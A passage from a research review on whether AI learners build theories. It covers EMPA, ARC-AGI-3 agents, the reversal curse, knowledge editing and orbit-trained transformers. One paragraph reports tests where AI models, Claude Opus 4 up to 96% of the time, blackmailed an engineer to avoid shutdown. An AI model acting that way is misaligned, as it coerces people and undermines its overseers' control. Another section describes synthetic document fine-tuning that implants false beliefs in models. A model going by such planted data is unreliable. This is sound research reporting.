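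A player who completes all five levels in 1,000 steps scores 0.005, about 1,600 times the score of a player who completes two of the five in 250,000 steps.

People generally finished a game within 1,000 actions. EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of theirs on 79 of the 90 games and exceeded theirs on about two-thirds. Double DQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In the game Bait, the player pushes boxes into holes to reach a key that opens the exit. EMPA solved all five levels in under 1,000 steps, about as fast as the median person. Double DQN needed 250,000 steps for the first two levels and had not solved the others after a million. In another game, Double DQN mastered four levels but failed the fifth because the obstacles had changed slightly.

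EMPA also needed an effective way to use its theory, just as Cyc had needed one to use its knowledge. When the researchers replaced EMPA's deliberate exploration with largely random moves, it failed about as many games as Double DQN did.

Tsividis and colleagues gave EMPA a lot to start with. It received a list of the objects and their positions, so it did not have to find them in an image. It assumed that objects affect each other only by contact and that the same contact always has the same effect, and it chose the effects from a list of 14, such as destroying, teleporting and picking up. It wrote its theories in a subset of the Video Game Description Language (VGDL), and many of the games came from a competition whose games are written in VGDL. EMPA could therefore nearly always express a game's true rules.

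Tsividis and colleagues wanted to measure how much the right background knowledge helps a learner, and they say that they do not regard Double DQN as a serious account of human learning. They found a gain in efficiency of up to a thousandfold, which is good evidence that a learner with the right framework needs few examples. The result does little to explain where the framework comes from, and they leave open whether the approach would work in worlds that match EMPA's language less closely.

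### Theories written as computer code

Since 2024, researchers have replaced the special language with ordinary computer code and had a language model write it. WorldCoder, one of the first such systems, builds a Python program that predicts what each action will do, and revises it when the predictions do not match what happened. *Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning* (2025) introduced TheoryCoder, a direct successor to EMPA that can handle games VGDL cannot express. It works as follows:

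1. Its theory starts as an empty function, which predicts that no action ever changes anything.
2. The system acts, and records every case in which the prediction was wrong.
3. A language model rewrites the function until it accounts for the recorded errors or the budget runs out.
4. One planner chooses broad steps, such as fetching a key, and another uses the function to work out the individual moves.

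An engineer still had to supply the broad steps of the original TheoryCoder. *Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents* (2026) describes a version that learns these steps too.

Such systems loosely approximate Bayesian inference. In a game without chance, a program that reproduces every observation has a likelihood of 1, and any other program has a likelihood of 0. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) points out that many programs will usually fit the same observations. The system therefore also needs something like a prior to choose among them, which some researchers supply by telling the language model to simplify its code. But the system typically keeps one current theory and repairs it, whereas a true Bayesian learner would track the probability of every alternative.

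### Results on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, suits this approach well. The system being tested receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a set of legal actions, but isn't told the objects, rules or goal. It scores 100% if it completes every level at least as efficiently as people playing for the first time.

Scores on the games that ARC Prize withholds for testing rose very quickly. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the best verified score as 0.51% in March and 7.78% in July. The later figures below come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September, and Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), which reports the December results. In the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. The alternative, a "provider adapter", also preserves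 the model's earlier reasoning from one move to the next.

| Model | Reported | Standard set-up | With provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | December | 81.2% | – |

Smaller systems also do well. The winner of the ARC-AGI-3 competition, in which entries run offline, scored 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports a score of 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard, with an open model running on a single graphics card. The agents test guesses about a game's rules with short bursts of actions, and keep files of the rules they have confirmed and the guesses they have ruled out.

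Zeng and colleagues' software, Schema, has a model write each game's mechanism as a program, test the program and use it to plan. On the 25 public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% in the official set-up and 95.35% with Schema. But OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the same model's score tripled when it retained its reasoning and compressed long conversations. Part of the improvement with Schema therefore comes from memory rather than explicit theories.

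*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) compared four versions of one system on the public games to separate some of the possible causes. The first only had to maintain a description of the game in words. The second also had to maintain a working program, the third was also regularly told to simplify that program, and the fourth also had tools for checking that the program reproduced every past observation exactly.

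| Model and reasoning effort | Words only | With program | With simplification | With checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

A better model or more time to reason often mattered more than the form of the theory. Having to maintain a program helped in only one of the four settings. The version with checking always scored highest, but its lead was as small as 0.6 points, and it used roughly two to three times the resources of the words-only version. With GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort, an updated words-only version completed all 183 levels and scored 96.0, compared with 98.8 for the version with checking.

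Each version played each game only once, so small differences may be due to chance. The public games also came out before GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, which may have been trained on them. This could inflate the scores, though it is less likely to explain why the versions scored so similarly.

These results count against the claim that a machine's theories must be in a formal language, but not against the broader claim that it needs theories, because even Rodionov's simplest version had to write one down and keep it up to date. That version could also write short pieces of code at any time. A fair test of the broader claim would need a version that kept no theory at all, and it would be hard to stop a capable model from forming one in its reasoning.

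Weaker models often failed because they lacked a good general rule. Rodionov cites an ARC Prize analysis of 160 playthroughs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Some agents detected an action's effect in one place but did not infer the rule behind it. Others treated the game like a familiar one, or completed an early level without learning anything that helped with the next.

### Who supplies the language?

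Kemp and Tenenbaum's program could find that colours form a ring only because "ring" was on its list of possible structures. Holyoak compares this with the work of Johannes Kepler, who spent years studying observations of Mars and took its orbit to be first a circle, then an oval and finally an ellipse. Along the way, he developed a rough physical account of how the Sun moves the planets. Choosing the best fit from a list leaves out most of that work.

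Kemp and Tenenbaum had shown that a more abstract set of rules could generate their eight forms, but someone has to supply those rules too. Lake, Lawrence and Tenenbaum (2016) accepted the criticism and built a model with no list of forms. It searches a much wider range of structures and favours those with few connections. This removes much of the designer's influence, but the model no longer produces the explicit claim that animals form a tree.

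Language models are less open to this objection. A system that writes unrestricted Python can express any rule that a computer can follow, so its designer doesn't need to know in advance what its theories will be about. According to ARC Prize, GPT-6 Astra also developed its own shorthand for tracking the state of a game and planning its moves, whereas EMPA's designers had to provide the equivalent.

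People still supply the ideas, though indirectly. A language model is trained on a huge amount of human writing and code, including descriptions of many games, so it already has concepts such as keys, doors and enemies. ARC Prize builds its games from "core knowledge" that people share, and people can solve all of them. The models therefore have to find the right combination of familiar ideas, but don't have to invent an idea that nobody has had. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to test the ability to invent such ideas in ARC-AGI-4, due in early 2027.

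### Can the search finish?

The number of possible theories grows very quickly with their size. Goodman and colleagues could examine all 691 of their theories only because they kept to 11 laws and four variables. With ten classes of object, EMPA's language already allows more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ different games.

EMPA can handle so many possible theories because it can split each one into parts and evaluate them separately. With 20 pairs of objects and ten possible effects for each pair, there are 10²⁰ possible combinations, but a learner that considers one pair at a time has only 200 possibilities to check. This works only if the parts are independent, and much of a theory's usefulness comes from how its parts depend on one another.

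Python programs do not divide so neatly, and there are far too many to list. A language model avoids the search by proposing a plausible program straight away, then uses the errors to find what to repair. This works very well on ARC-AGI-3, but it is not guaranteed to work. If the first idea is badly wrong, the system may keep patching it. In one of Rodionov's discarded runs, the agent took 1,008 actions on a level that takes people about 61. He later added a prompt that tells a struggling agent to look for evidence it has overlooked and form a new hypothesis.

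The method also relies on tests that are quick to run and give clear results. An agent in a game can check a new theory against its whole history without making another move, and a single wrongly predicted cell proves that something is wrong. Someone with a theory about why birds migrate has no such record to check, and a failed prediction may only mean that the weather was unusual. EMPA's assumption that the same contact always has the same effect would fail there. Tsividis and colleagues suggest that a Bayesian learner could add a level to its hierarchy for theories about how reliable the laws are, but they did not build one.

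## Language models taught new facts one at a time

If someone tells a system like Cyc that the footballer Lionel Messi now plays for Inter Miami, it can use suitable rules about teams and players to infer which league he plays in and which country he probably lives in. A language model has no separate place to store a new fact. Its developers can either fine-tune it, which changes weights that also encode everything else it has learned, or put the fact in the prompt.

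Researchers have used both methods to study how learning one new fact affects the rest of a model's knowledge. Their experiments mostly test the first use of a theory, inferring what was never stated. They also help to distinguish two possible faults: having no theory that the new fact fits into, and having one but failing to connect the fact to it.

### Facts that work in one direction

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested whether language models can make a very simple inference, that if Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey Through Time", then the director of "A Journey Through Time" is Daphne Barrington. The researchers invented celebrities and wrote three groups of 30 facts about them, with 30 wordings of each fact. The name always came before the description in the first group and after it in the second. The third group used both orders, which gave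 the models a chance to learn that such facts can be reversed. The researchers fine-tuned several models on these sentences and then asked about the first two groups in both directions. The largest version of GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, scored as follows.

| Order in training | Asked in the same order | Asked in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

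After training on sentences that put the name first, the models did not give the right name a higher probability than a random name from the same data. More data, other models and a question-and-answer format did not help.

GPT-4 had a similar weakness with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when Berglund and colleagues gave it the parent's name, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it could say who Tom Cruise's mother is, but not who her son is. OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 to avoid revealing information about private individuals, which would lower the 33% figure. But the Llama-1 models, which had no such training, were also much better at naming the parent than the celebrity.

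However, models can easily reverse the sentence when it is in the prompt. So they can apply the principle that if A is B, then B is A, but fine-tuning on the sentence did not lead them to apply it.

The likely cause is that these models learn by predicting what comes next. Training on "Daphne Barrington is the director of..." changes the weights so that the name leads to the description, but doesn't train the model to get from the description to the name. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) supports this explanation. GLM, a model trained to fill gaps in text, got about 80% on one version of the task, where Llama got 0%. A different method of fine-tuning raised Llama's score by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text both forwards and with the word order reversed, keeping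 names intact. They point out that even training on the whole internet would not solve the problem, because so many facts are rare. These remedies give the model practice in the missing direction, but do not get it to apply a general rule to a new fact.

Models also have trouble with facts that involve several people. Ma, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization ≠ Understanding*, invented 500 facts with at least three roles each, such as a director called Paxton presenting a film idea to a producer and an actor. They fine-tuned ten open models on ten wordings of every fact. The models then completed 76–87% of the training sentences exactly, but gave exactly the right answer to only 10–24% of questions about who had played which role. Adding some of these questions to the training data raised the scores by at most 12 points. The reversal curse may again explain part of the difficulty, because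 the models were trained only to complete each sentence after its first verb and so had no practice in producing a name that came before it, such as Paxton's.

### Correcting one fact and disturbing others

Other researchers have tried to change a single fact by working out which weights to alter. Many of their methods treat one layer of the network as a table W, which turns a key k (a vector standing for, say, Messi) into a value v (a vector from which later layers get the answer). To replace v with a new value v*, the simplest method adds this to the table:

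Δ = (v* − v)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

The key k now gives exactly v*. But another fact with a key k′ uses the same table, and its value moves too, by

Δk′ = (v* − v) · (k·k′) / (k·k)

If the two keys have the same length and overlap by 0.3, the second fact's value moves 30% as far in the same direction. The edit therefore spreads according to how similar the keys are. The correct result depends on what the facts mean, so Messi's league should change to a particular new answer and his mother should stay the same, however similar the keys. ROME, a well-known editing method, uses a more careful version of this calculation.

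Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested whether the right facts change. They took thousands of facts from the database Wikidata, edited them into models and asked about related facts up to two steps away. If the edit gives the musician Prince a new brother, for example, they ask about:

- what follows logically, such as who the new brother's siblings are;
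- what the new brother does for a living;
- who the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records are, since Prince founded it;
- the siblings of "Prince Roger Nelson", which is Prince's full name;
- Prince's other siblings, who should still be his siblings;
- Prince's mother, who should not change.

The researchers counted only edits that had worked, and only related facts that the model had got right beforehand. Even so, the average scores of the three editing methods ranged from 38% to 66%. The methods nearly always carried the change over to a person's other names, but did much worse on most of the other tests. On questions about logical consequences, ROME scored 53.8% with the model GPT-J when the edited facts were chosen at random, but only 5.5% when they were about popular subjects, which have many connected facts. In at least 68% of a sample of failures, the models gave a wrong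 or unrelated answer or avoided the question, rather than repeating the old answer.

The best method left the weights unchanged and began the prompt with a sentence such as "Imagine that Prince's brother would have been...". With this method, GPT-3 averaged between 78% and 90%. On the 7-billion-weight version of Llama, the method beat ROME by 29 points.

Editing methods have improved since then, but not by much. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, tried five of them on GPT-J. On average, the edits changed 63% of the facts that should have changed, but also 65% of the facts that should have stayed the same. AlphaEdit, one of the newer methods, changed more of the facts it should have than ROME did (67% against 60%), but also more of the facts it shouldn't have (71% against 66%). GPT-J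 dates from 2021 and has only 6 billion weights, so these figures are better evidence about the methods than about what a current model could do.

Huang and colleagues found that edits do the most damage where the facts that should stay the same lie close together, as the formula suggests. Before changing any weights, their own method uses logical rules to work out which related facts should change, rather than relying on the edit to change them. It then plans all the changes together, and rejects the edit if they can't fit. This improved both measures by at least 7%.

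### A city known only by its distances

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Connecting the Dots* that, despite these failures, fine-tuning can teach a model to do more than repeat things. They labelled Paris "City 50337" and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on examples that each gave its distance or direction from a known city, such as 16,900 km from Sydney. They did the same for Tokyo, New York, São Paulo and Lagos, with about 5,000 examples for each city.

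A single distance places the city somewhere on a large circle. A second narrows this to two points at most, and a third usually leaves only one. The researchers used only cities at least 2,000 km away, so that the model could not guess a near neighbour, and slightly altered the distances so that they would not match any the model had memorised. They asked the model to name the city without giving it the distances in the prompt or letting it reason in writing first, and it was right 56% of the time. When they asked about a common food there and offered dishes from neighbouring countries as the alternatives, the model gave the correct dish an average probability of 57%.

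This counts as joining scattered facts because no single example identifies the city, and none mentions food or asks for a name. The model had to combine many examples with the geography it had learned in pretraining. To rule out lucky guesses, the researchers also asked about the other labels, and the model gave the same answers less often. Once the model treats City 50337 as Paris, everything it has learned about Paris applies to the new label. For the same reason, small networks seem to learn a new item quickly when it fits a pattern they already have. Daphne Barrington fits no such pattern, because the model has learned only one sentence about her.

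The same explanation may account for an apparent exception to the reversal curse. Treutlein and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on the inputs and outputs of 19 unnamed functions, such as x + 14. The model could often write out the function in Python. It could also work backwards from an output to the input, although it had been trained only to go forwards. They suggest it could do this because it had learned about such functions and their inverses in pretraining.

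The ability was unreliable. The model had difficulty with more complicated functions, and it did only slightly better than the baseline when combining two functions it had learned separately. In another task, each group of examples came from one of two functions, without a label identifying which. GPT-3.5 learned to predict the outputs almost perfectly but did poorly when asked which functions it had been using. ChatGPT had the opposite problem with chess, where it could state a rule but not follow it. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that the researchers gave to both.

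### The same facts in the prompt and in the weights

*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of teaching the same facts to Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The researchers either fine-tuned the model on a set of documents or put all or a large part of the set in the prompt. Many of the documents used nonsense words, so the model could not already have learned the answers.

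On the invented celebrities from the reversal experiment, the model was almost perfect when the facts were in the prompt and close to zero after fine-tuning, which is worse than guessing. The researchers compared the probabilities of four names, and the fine-tuned model always preferred names it had practised producing, whatever the description said. Putting the facts in the prompt also gave much better results on syllogisms, such as inferring that all troff are yomp from the statements that all glon are yomp and all troff are glon.

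The most relevant test used 2,200 short articles describing a hierarchy of 110 kinds of animals and objects, based on real ones but with every noun, verb and adjective replaced. This time, fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals, probably because other facts offered another route to the answer. A model that has learned that birds include eagles may be unable to reverse this, but learning that eagles have wings could still lead it to "eagles are birds". A connected body of facts therefore makes up for some of what fine-tuning misses, although putting the articles in the prompt still worked better.

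For some categories, the articles stated only the larger category each belongs to. The model had to infer everything else, as the child does on learning that an iguana is an animal. Fine-tuning worked badly here, and putting the articles in the prompt hardly helped. This is the result most favourable to Marcus and Davis, but it comes from one older model working with thousands of nonsense words, and the researchers found that long prompts and nonsense words both made the task harder.

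They then narrowed the gap by having the model draw inferences from the documents before fine-tuning. They asked it to rephrase and reverse each sentence, and also gave it the whole set of documents in a prompt and asked what followed from each one. When they added these inferences to the training data, fine-tuning improved greatly and in many cases worked better than putting the documents in the prompt. Lenat and Marcus had wanted Cyc to write out the consequences of its axioms for language models to learn, but here the model wrote out the consequences of the documents itself. The inferences added no information about the world beyond what the documents already implied.

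In Treutlein and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning worked better than putting examples in the prompt. But the prompts held at most 200 examples, compared with as many as 32,000 in fine-tuning, and the researchers didn't let the model reason before answering. The inference also differed from reversing a sentence, which takes one fact and a rule. Locating a city means combining many noisy measurements, which gradual changes to weights do well.

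In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) offer a general explanation. They argue that neural networks mostly fail to learn things they have no use for yet, because training stores only what helps with the current task. Rats can learn such things. In experiments that began in the 1920s, rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty explored a maze and ignored the food and water in it. When they were later hungry or thirsty, they ran straight to the right place.

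They claim, roughly, that training a model to answer one question about a text will not generally enable it to answer a different question about that text when the text is not in the prompt, even if it has learned from other examples how to answer questions of the second kind. For example, suppose a model trained on "Plato taught Aristotle" learns to answer "Who did Plato teach?" It can also answer "Who taught Aristotle?" if the original sentence is in the prompt, but generally not otherwise.

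They propose keeping the original texts and putting the relevant one back into the prompt when a question comes up. They compare this to the way the hippocampus lets people recall particular experiences. Unlike training on inferences, this doesn't require anyone to guess in advance what someone will ask. In their tests, a system that did this could use what it had read much more flexibly. However, they gave it an ideal search method that always found the relevant text, which a real system would have to find for itself.

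### How deeply a model holds an implanted fact

A model may repeat a new fact without using it for anything else. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) therefore measured what they call belief depth, by testing whether a model applies an implanted fact in other settings, defends it when challenged, and represents it internally the way it represents true facts. They implanted false facts, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F).

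Their most successful method was synthetic document fine-tuning, which has three steps:

1. Someone describes in several paragraphs a world in which the fact is true, including the background and some consequences.
2. A language model writes 40,000 documents set in that world, such as news reports, academic papers and textbook chapters.
3. The developers fine-tune the model on these documents, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages.

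A version of Llama with 70 billion weights then used the false temperature when writing software for a smart oven, and in less obvious places, such as when estimating a bakery's spending on equipment maintenance. For most of the facts, it kept to the false claim when the researchers told it that its training had included something untrue, and when another model argued against the claim for four turns. A model that had only read the fact in its prompt used it about as widely, but often gave it up when challenged. AlphaEdit did badly on nearly everything.

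The exceptions were claims that contradict basic knowledge. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, when it actually weakens with the square. The model used the false law to solve physics problems, and the law even affected its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Yet when the researchers showed it a text stating the law and asked what was wrong, it could identify the law as false. Like diSessa's student with her two accounts of a thrown ball, it gave different answers depending on how the question came up. A false law of gravity conflicts with much more of what the model has learned than a false baking temperature does. The difficulty of replacing the true law is some evidence that the model's knowledge of physics is connected, since an isolated fact would have been as easy to replace as the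 temperature.

The description and the documents supply many of a fact's consequences, so the results do not show that a model works them out by itself. Slocum and colleagues also found that the variety of the documents mattered, and that training on rewordings of the description gave weaker results. As with Lampinen's added inferences, the connections are made before the model is trained, and teaching one fact takes tens of thousands of documents.

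Sutradhar and Roger (2026) report in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* that training a model in this way on a single fact also has a side effect: the model becomes worse at telling real things from invented ones. To avoid training a new model for every fact, the researchers looked for a way to make one model accept any fact placed in a marked part of its prompt.

An ordinary 8-billion-weight version of Qwen3 often went along with such a fact, but almost always mentioned that it came from the prompt. On simple questions, the model acted on the fact without mentioning the source only 9% of the time. Sutradhar and Roger also translated the model's internal activity into words. Words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared much more often than usual when the model was processing a false fact, so it could use the fact while still representing it as untrue.

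They then trained the model on documents about many other facts, each with the relevant fact in the prompt. The model accepted new facts 65% of the time after training on 100 facts, and 86% of the time after training on 10,000. The internal signs of falsehood largely disappeared. But the model still gave up these new facts more easily in an argument than facts it had learned by training on documents about them. It is evidently easier for the model to use a fact from the prompt than to treat it as true, and that reluctance is sensible when the fact is false.

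### Missing facts and facts that are hard to recall

A model can answer a question wrongly even when the fact is stored in its weights. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They checked whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the original article up to the point where the fact appears and asking it to continue or to answer a question. They checked whether it could recall the fact by asking about it without the article, in both directions and in different wordings.

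GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored between 95% and 98% of the facts, but without reasoning first they could not reliably recall about a quarter to a third of them. Rare facts were the hardest to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-read articles, nearly the same share as from the most-read ones. But it could directly recall only 63.3% of the facts it had stored from the least-read articles, compared with 84.6% for the most-read.

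When the leading models could reason before answering, they recalled 40–65% of the stored facts they had previously missed. They gained far less on facts they had not stored, so reasoning seems mainly to help them retrieve what they have stored. The gap between storage and recall is partly due to how the two were defined, since a fact counted as stored if the model passed either of two tests but as recalled only if it passed all four. These definitions can't explain why reasoning helps so much more with stored facts.

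The reversal curse was much weaker in these models. GPT-5 recalled 83% of its stored facts when asked in the original direction and 74% in reverse, and reasoning reduced the gap to 2 points. In multiple-choice questions, the reverse direction was no harder. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the connection in both directions and only have trouble recalling it in reverse.

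The multiple-choice result has another explanation. If the question asks which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, and Oasis is one of the choices, the model can start from Oasis and check whether the Boardwalk follows, which is the direction it learned. Reasoning may help in the same way, by letting the model think of several bands and check each one. Lampinen's test of the invented celebrities did not put the possible names in the prompt, so the fine-tuned model could not check each name this way, and it failed. Facts from Wikipedia have also usually appeared in many other texts, sometimes in the opposite order. The models' weights may therefore still be as one-sided as Berglund and colleagues found, at least for facts that appear in only one order, but a model that reasons can often get round the problem.

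### Teaching reasons and teaching cases

If models connect isolated facts poorly, it may help to teach them the reasons that link those facts. Anthropic has tried this with its models' behaviour. In its earlier tests, AI models from several companies faced invented ethical dilemmas, and some blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's post *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 did this up to 96% of the time, but that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done it in the test.

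*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training this behaviour out of older Claude models. Training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its score on the test but not its behaviour in separate audits. The researchers also trained models to give good advice to users who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking rules or avoiding oversight. Although the user, not the AI, faced the dilemma in these examples, the training reduced the model's own misbehaviour in the test to about zero. Training on stories about AIs that behave well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic explains how Claude should act and why.

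The model trained on similar cases is like a student who has memorised the answers to last year's exam. The advice and the constitution gave principles that apply to many situations, and models trained on them used those principles in a situation the training had not covered. This is what Marcus and Davis would expect of knowledge organised by a theory. But the kinds of training also differed in ways other than whether they gave reasons. For instance, the advice covered different situations, and the stories worked partly by example. The training also concerned values rather than facts, so the experiment supports the point about new facts only by analogy.

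### Whether the theory or the connection is missing

A model that cannot infer "B is A" after fine-tuning on "A is B" can usually do so when "A is B" is in its prompt. With the relevant facts in the prompt, it can also complete syllogisms and work out some of the effects of an edit. The prompt adds only the facts, so the general principles needed for these simple inferences must already be in the model's weights. The main fault in these cases is therefore in how the model learns. Training on a new fact changes the weights enough for the model to reproduce it, but doesn't bring in the general knowledge that would show what else follows.

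Marcus and Davis's argument is about the facts a system acquires, and a model can have much of the general knowledge they ask for without connecting new facts to it. The City 50337 result shows that this connection can sometimes form during fine-tuning, when many examples point to something the model has already learned about. A single sentence about a stranger provides much less evidence for such a connection.

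The evidence does not show that the models have rich theories. Most of the inferences need only a rule of logic or a fact one or two steps away. Gemini 1.5 Flash did poorly when it had to infer everything about a category from the larger category it belonged to, even with the articles in its prompt. Much of the evidence also comes from models that are small or several years old, because outside researchers can rarely fine-tune the best ones. Newer models can make up for some of the missing connections by reasoning when they receive a question, but they must repeat that reasoning each time someone asks.

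## A transformer trained on planetary orbits

Language models learn from text that already contains people's theories, so a model that correctly works out the force on a planet may be using what it read about Newton. To find out whether prediction alone can lead a network to a theory, researchers have to train it on data that contain no theories. Planetary motion suits this purpose because astronomers could predict it well before they could explain it. In the early 1600s Kepler's ellipses, which have the Sun at one focus (one of two special points inside the curve), were enough to predict the planets' positions. Later that century Isaac Newton explained the ellipses by a force, gravity, and the same law covered moons, comets and falling objects.

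Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on Kepler's task of predicting planets' positions and then tested whether it had learned Newton's theory. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, and recorded the positions of all the bodies at intervals of a week or six months. To turn the positions into tokens, the units that a transformer reads, they divided each coordinate's range into 7,000 bins. They trained the transformer, which had 109 million weights, on 20 billion of these tokens to predict the next position.

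The network became very accurate, with an R² above 0.9999 on new solar systems. (R² is the share of the variation in a quantity that a prediction accounts for, so 1 is perfect.) A rule that just repeats the planet's last position had a squared error about 6,000 times larger one step ahead and about 1,000 times larger a hundred steps ahead.

### The inductive bias probe

How a learner generalises from a little data reveals its inductive bias. Vafa and colleagues used this to design a test that they call an inductive bias probe:

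1. The researchers choose a world model to test for. It specifies which state each input is in.
2. They make many small datasets in which the label depends only on the state.
3. They fine-tune a separate copy of the network on each dataset and record its predictions for other inputs.
4. They check whether the network treats like states alike and unlike states differently.

Their simplest example is a walker on a line with five positions, starting at position 1. The network reads sequences of moves. "Right, right, left" and "right, stay" both end at position 2, and "right, right" ends at position 3. For each small dataset, a coin toss gives every position the label 0 or 1. A network that keeps track of the position should always give the first two sequences the same label and give the third a different label about half the time.

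Two formulas measure this when there are finitely many states:

R-IB = average of 1[m(x) = m(x′)] over pairs in the same state

D-IB = 1 − average of 1[m(x) = m(x′)] over pairs in different states

Here m(x) is the fine-tuned network's prediction for input x, and 1[…] equals 1 if the two predictions match and 0 if they don't. Both averages also run over all the small datasets. R-IB measures how often the network makes the same prediction for inputs that share a state, and D-IB measures how often it makes different predictions for inputs with different states. Both are necessary because a network that always predicts 1 has a perfect R-IB but a D-IB of zero. The researchers rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model.

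On the five-position line, the transformer scored 0.48 for R-IB and 0.68 for D-IB, although its top prediction for the next move was always legal. An LSTM, an older design that processes a sequence one item at a time and updates a running memory, scored 0.78 and 0.92. The transformer's poor result is therefore partly due to its design, not just to learning by prediction.

An orbit's state consists of the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities, all of which are continuous quantities. To test the orbit network, the researchers made 100 small datasets whose labels were simple functions of these quantities, and compared the network's predictions with those of a model that was given the true state. The network often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in very similar states.

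### A different law of gravity for each sample

They also tested directly for Newton's law, which says that the force between a planet and its star is

F = G·m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. They first fine-tuned the network on the orbits of the Sun's eight planets, with the correct force at 1% of the points. Its predictions for the other points were poor.

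They then fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in about 10,000 simulated systems, and used symbolic regression to find the law its predictions followed. In symbolic regression, a program searches for a formula that fits some data. It combines the variables using a set of operations (here addition, multiplication, reciprocals, sines, cosines and exponentials) and keeps the formulas that fit well without being too long.

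The researchers did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different wrong laws. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), so distance would have no effect. Another made it proportional to sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁), so the force would rise and fall repeatedly as a planet moved away from its star. The same search found Newton's law all five times when applied to a simple comparison model, which had the true state and predicted each force from the two most similar cases in its training data.

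Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. This slightly overstates the result, because the same fine-tuned network made the predictions for all five samples. More probably, its predictions follow no simple formula, and the search returned a different bad approximation for each sample. In either case, the predictions did not follow Newton's law.

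A better objection is that the comparison model had an unfair advantage because it had the masses and the network didn't. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but that mass hardly affects its orbit, so nobody could work it out from the positions alone. The researchers partly dealt with this by giving the network two correct forces from each system it was tested on. Within one system only the distance changes, so one known force is enough to calculate the rest. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies of similar mass, whose movements do reveal both masses. This time the search produced a force proportional to m₁/eʳ, which at least falls with distance but is still wrong.

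### Othello boards that allow the same moves

Vafa and colleagues also applied their probe to networks trained on 20 million games of Othello. Their results were less favourable than the 2023 finding, accepted by Marcus, that such a network keeps a model of the board. The trained transformer ranked a legal move first 99.9% of the time, but scored only 0.70 for R-IB and 0.62 for D-IB. A transformer with no training on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84.

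The researchers suspected that the networks were grouping boards by which moves they allow. Two boards can have different discs on them and still allow the same next moves, and a network that only has to predict moves can ignore the difference. The transformer's D-IB scores support this, at 0.46 for pairs of different boards that allow the same moves and 0.63 for pairs that allow different ones. When the researchers fine-tuned Mamba, another kind of network, to reproduce the whole board, it often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves.

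Their results also show that the networks learned more about the board than this. They fine-tuned transformers to judge which colour had more discs; the legal moves do not determine this. The transformer trained on Othello was right 96% of the time and the untrained one 75%. Information about the full board must therefore be available for new tasks, even if the network does not rely on it when it learns from only a hundred arbitrary labels. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) points out that different tests for a world model can lead to different conclusions. In Othello, the conclusion depends on whether "having" a world model means storing the board, being able to learn from it, or using it by default.

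### Three changes that let a network compute forces

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the orbit network's failure to three choices in how it was built and trained.

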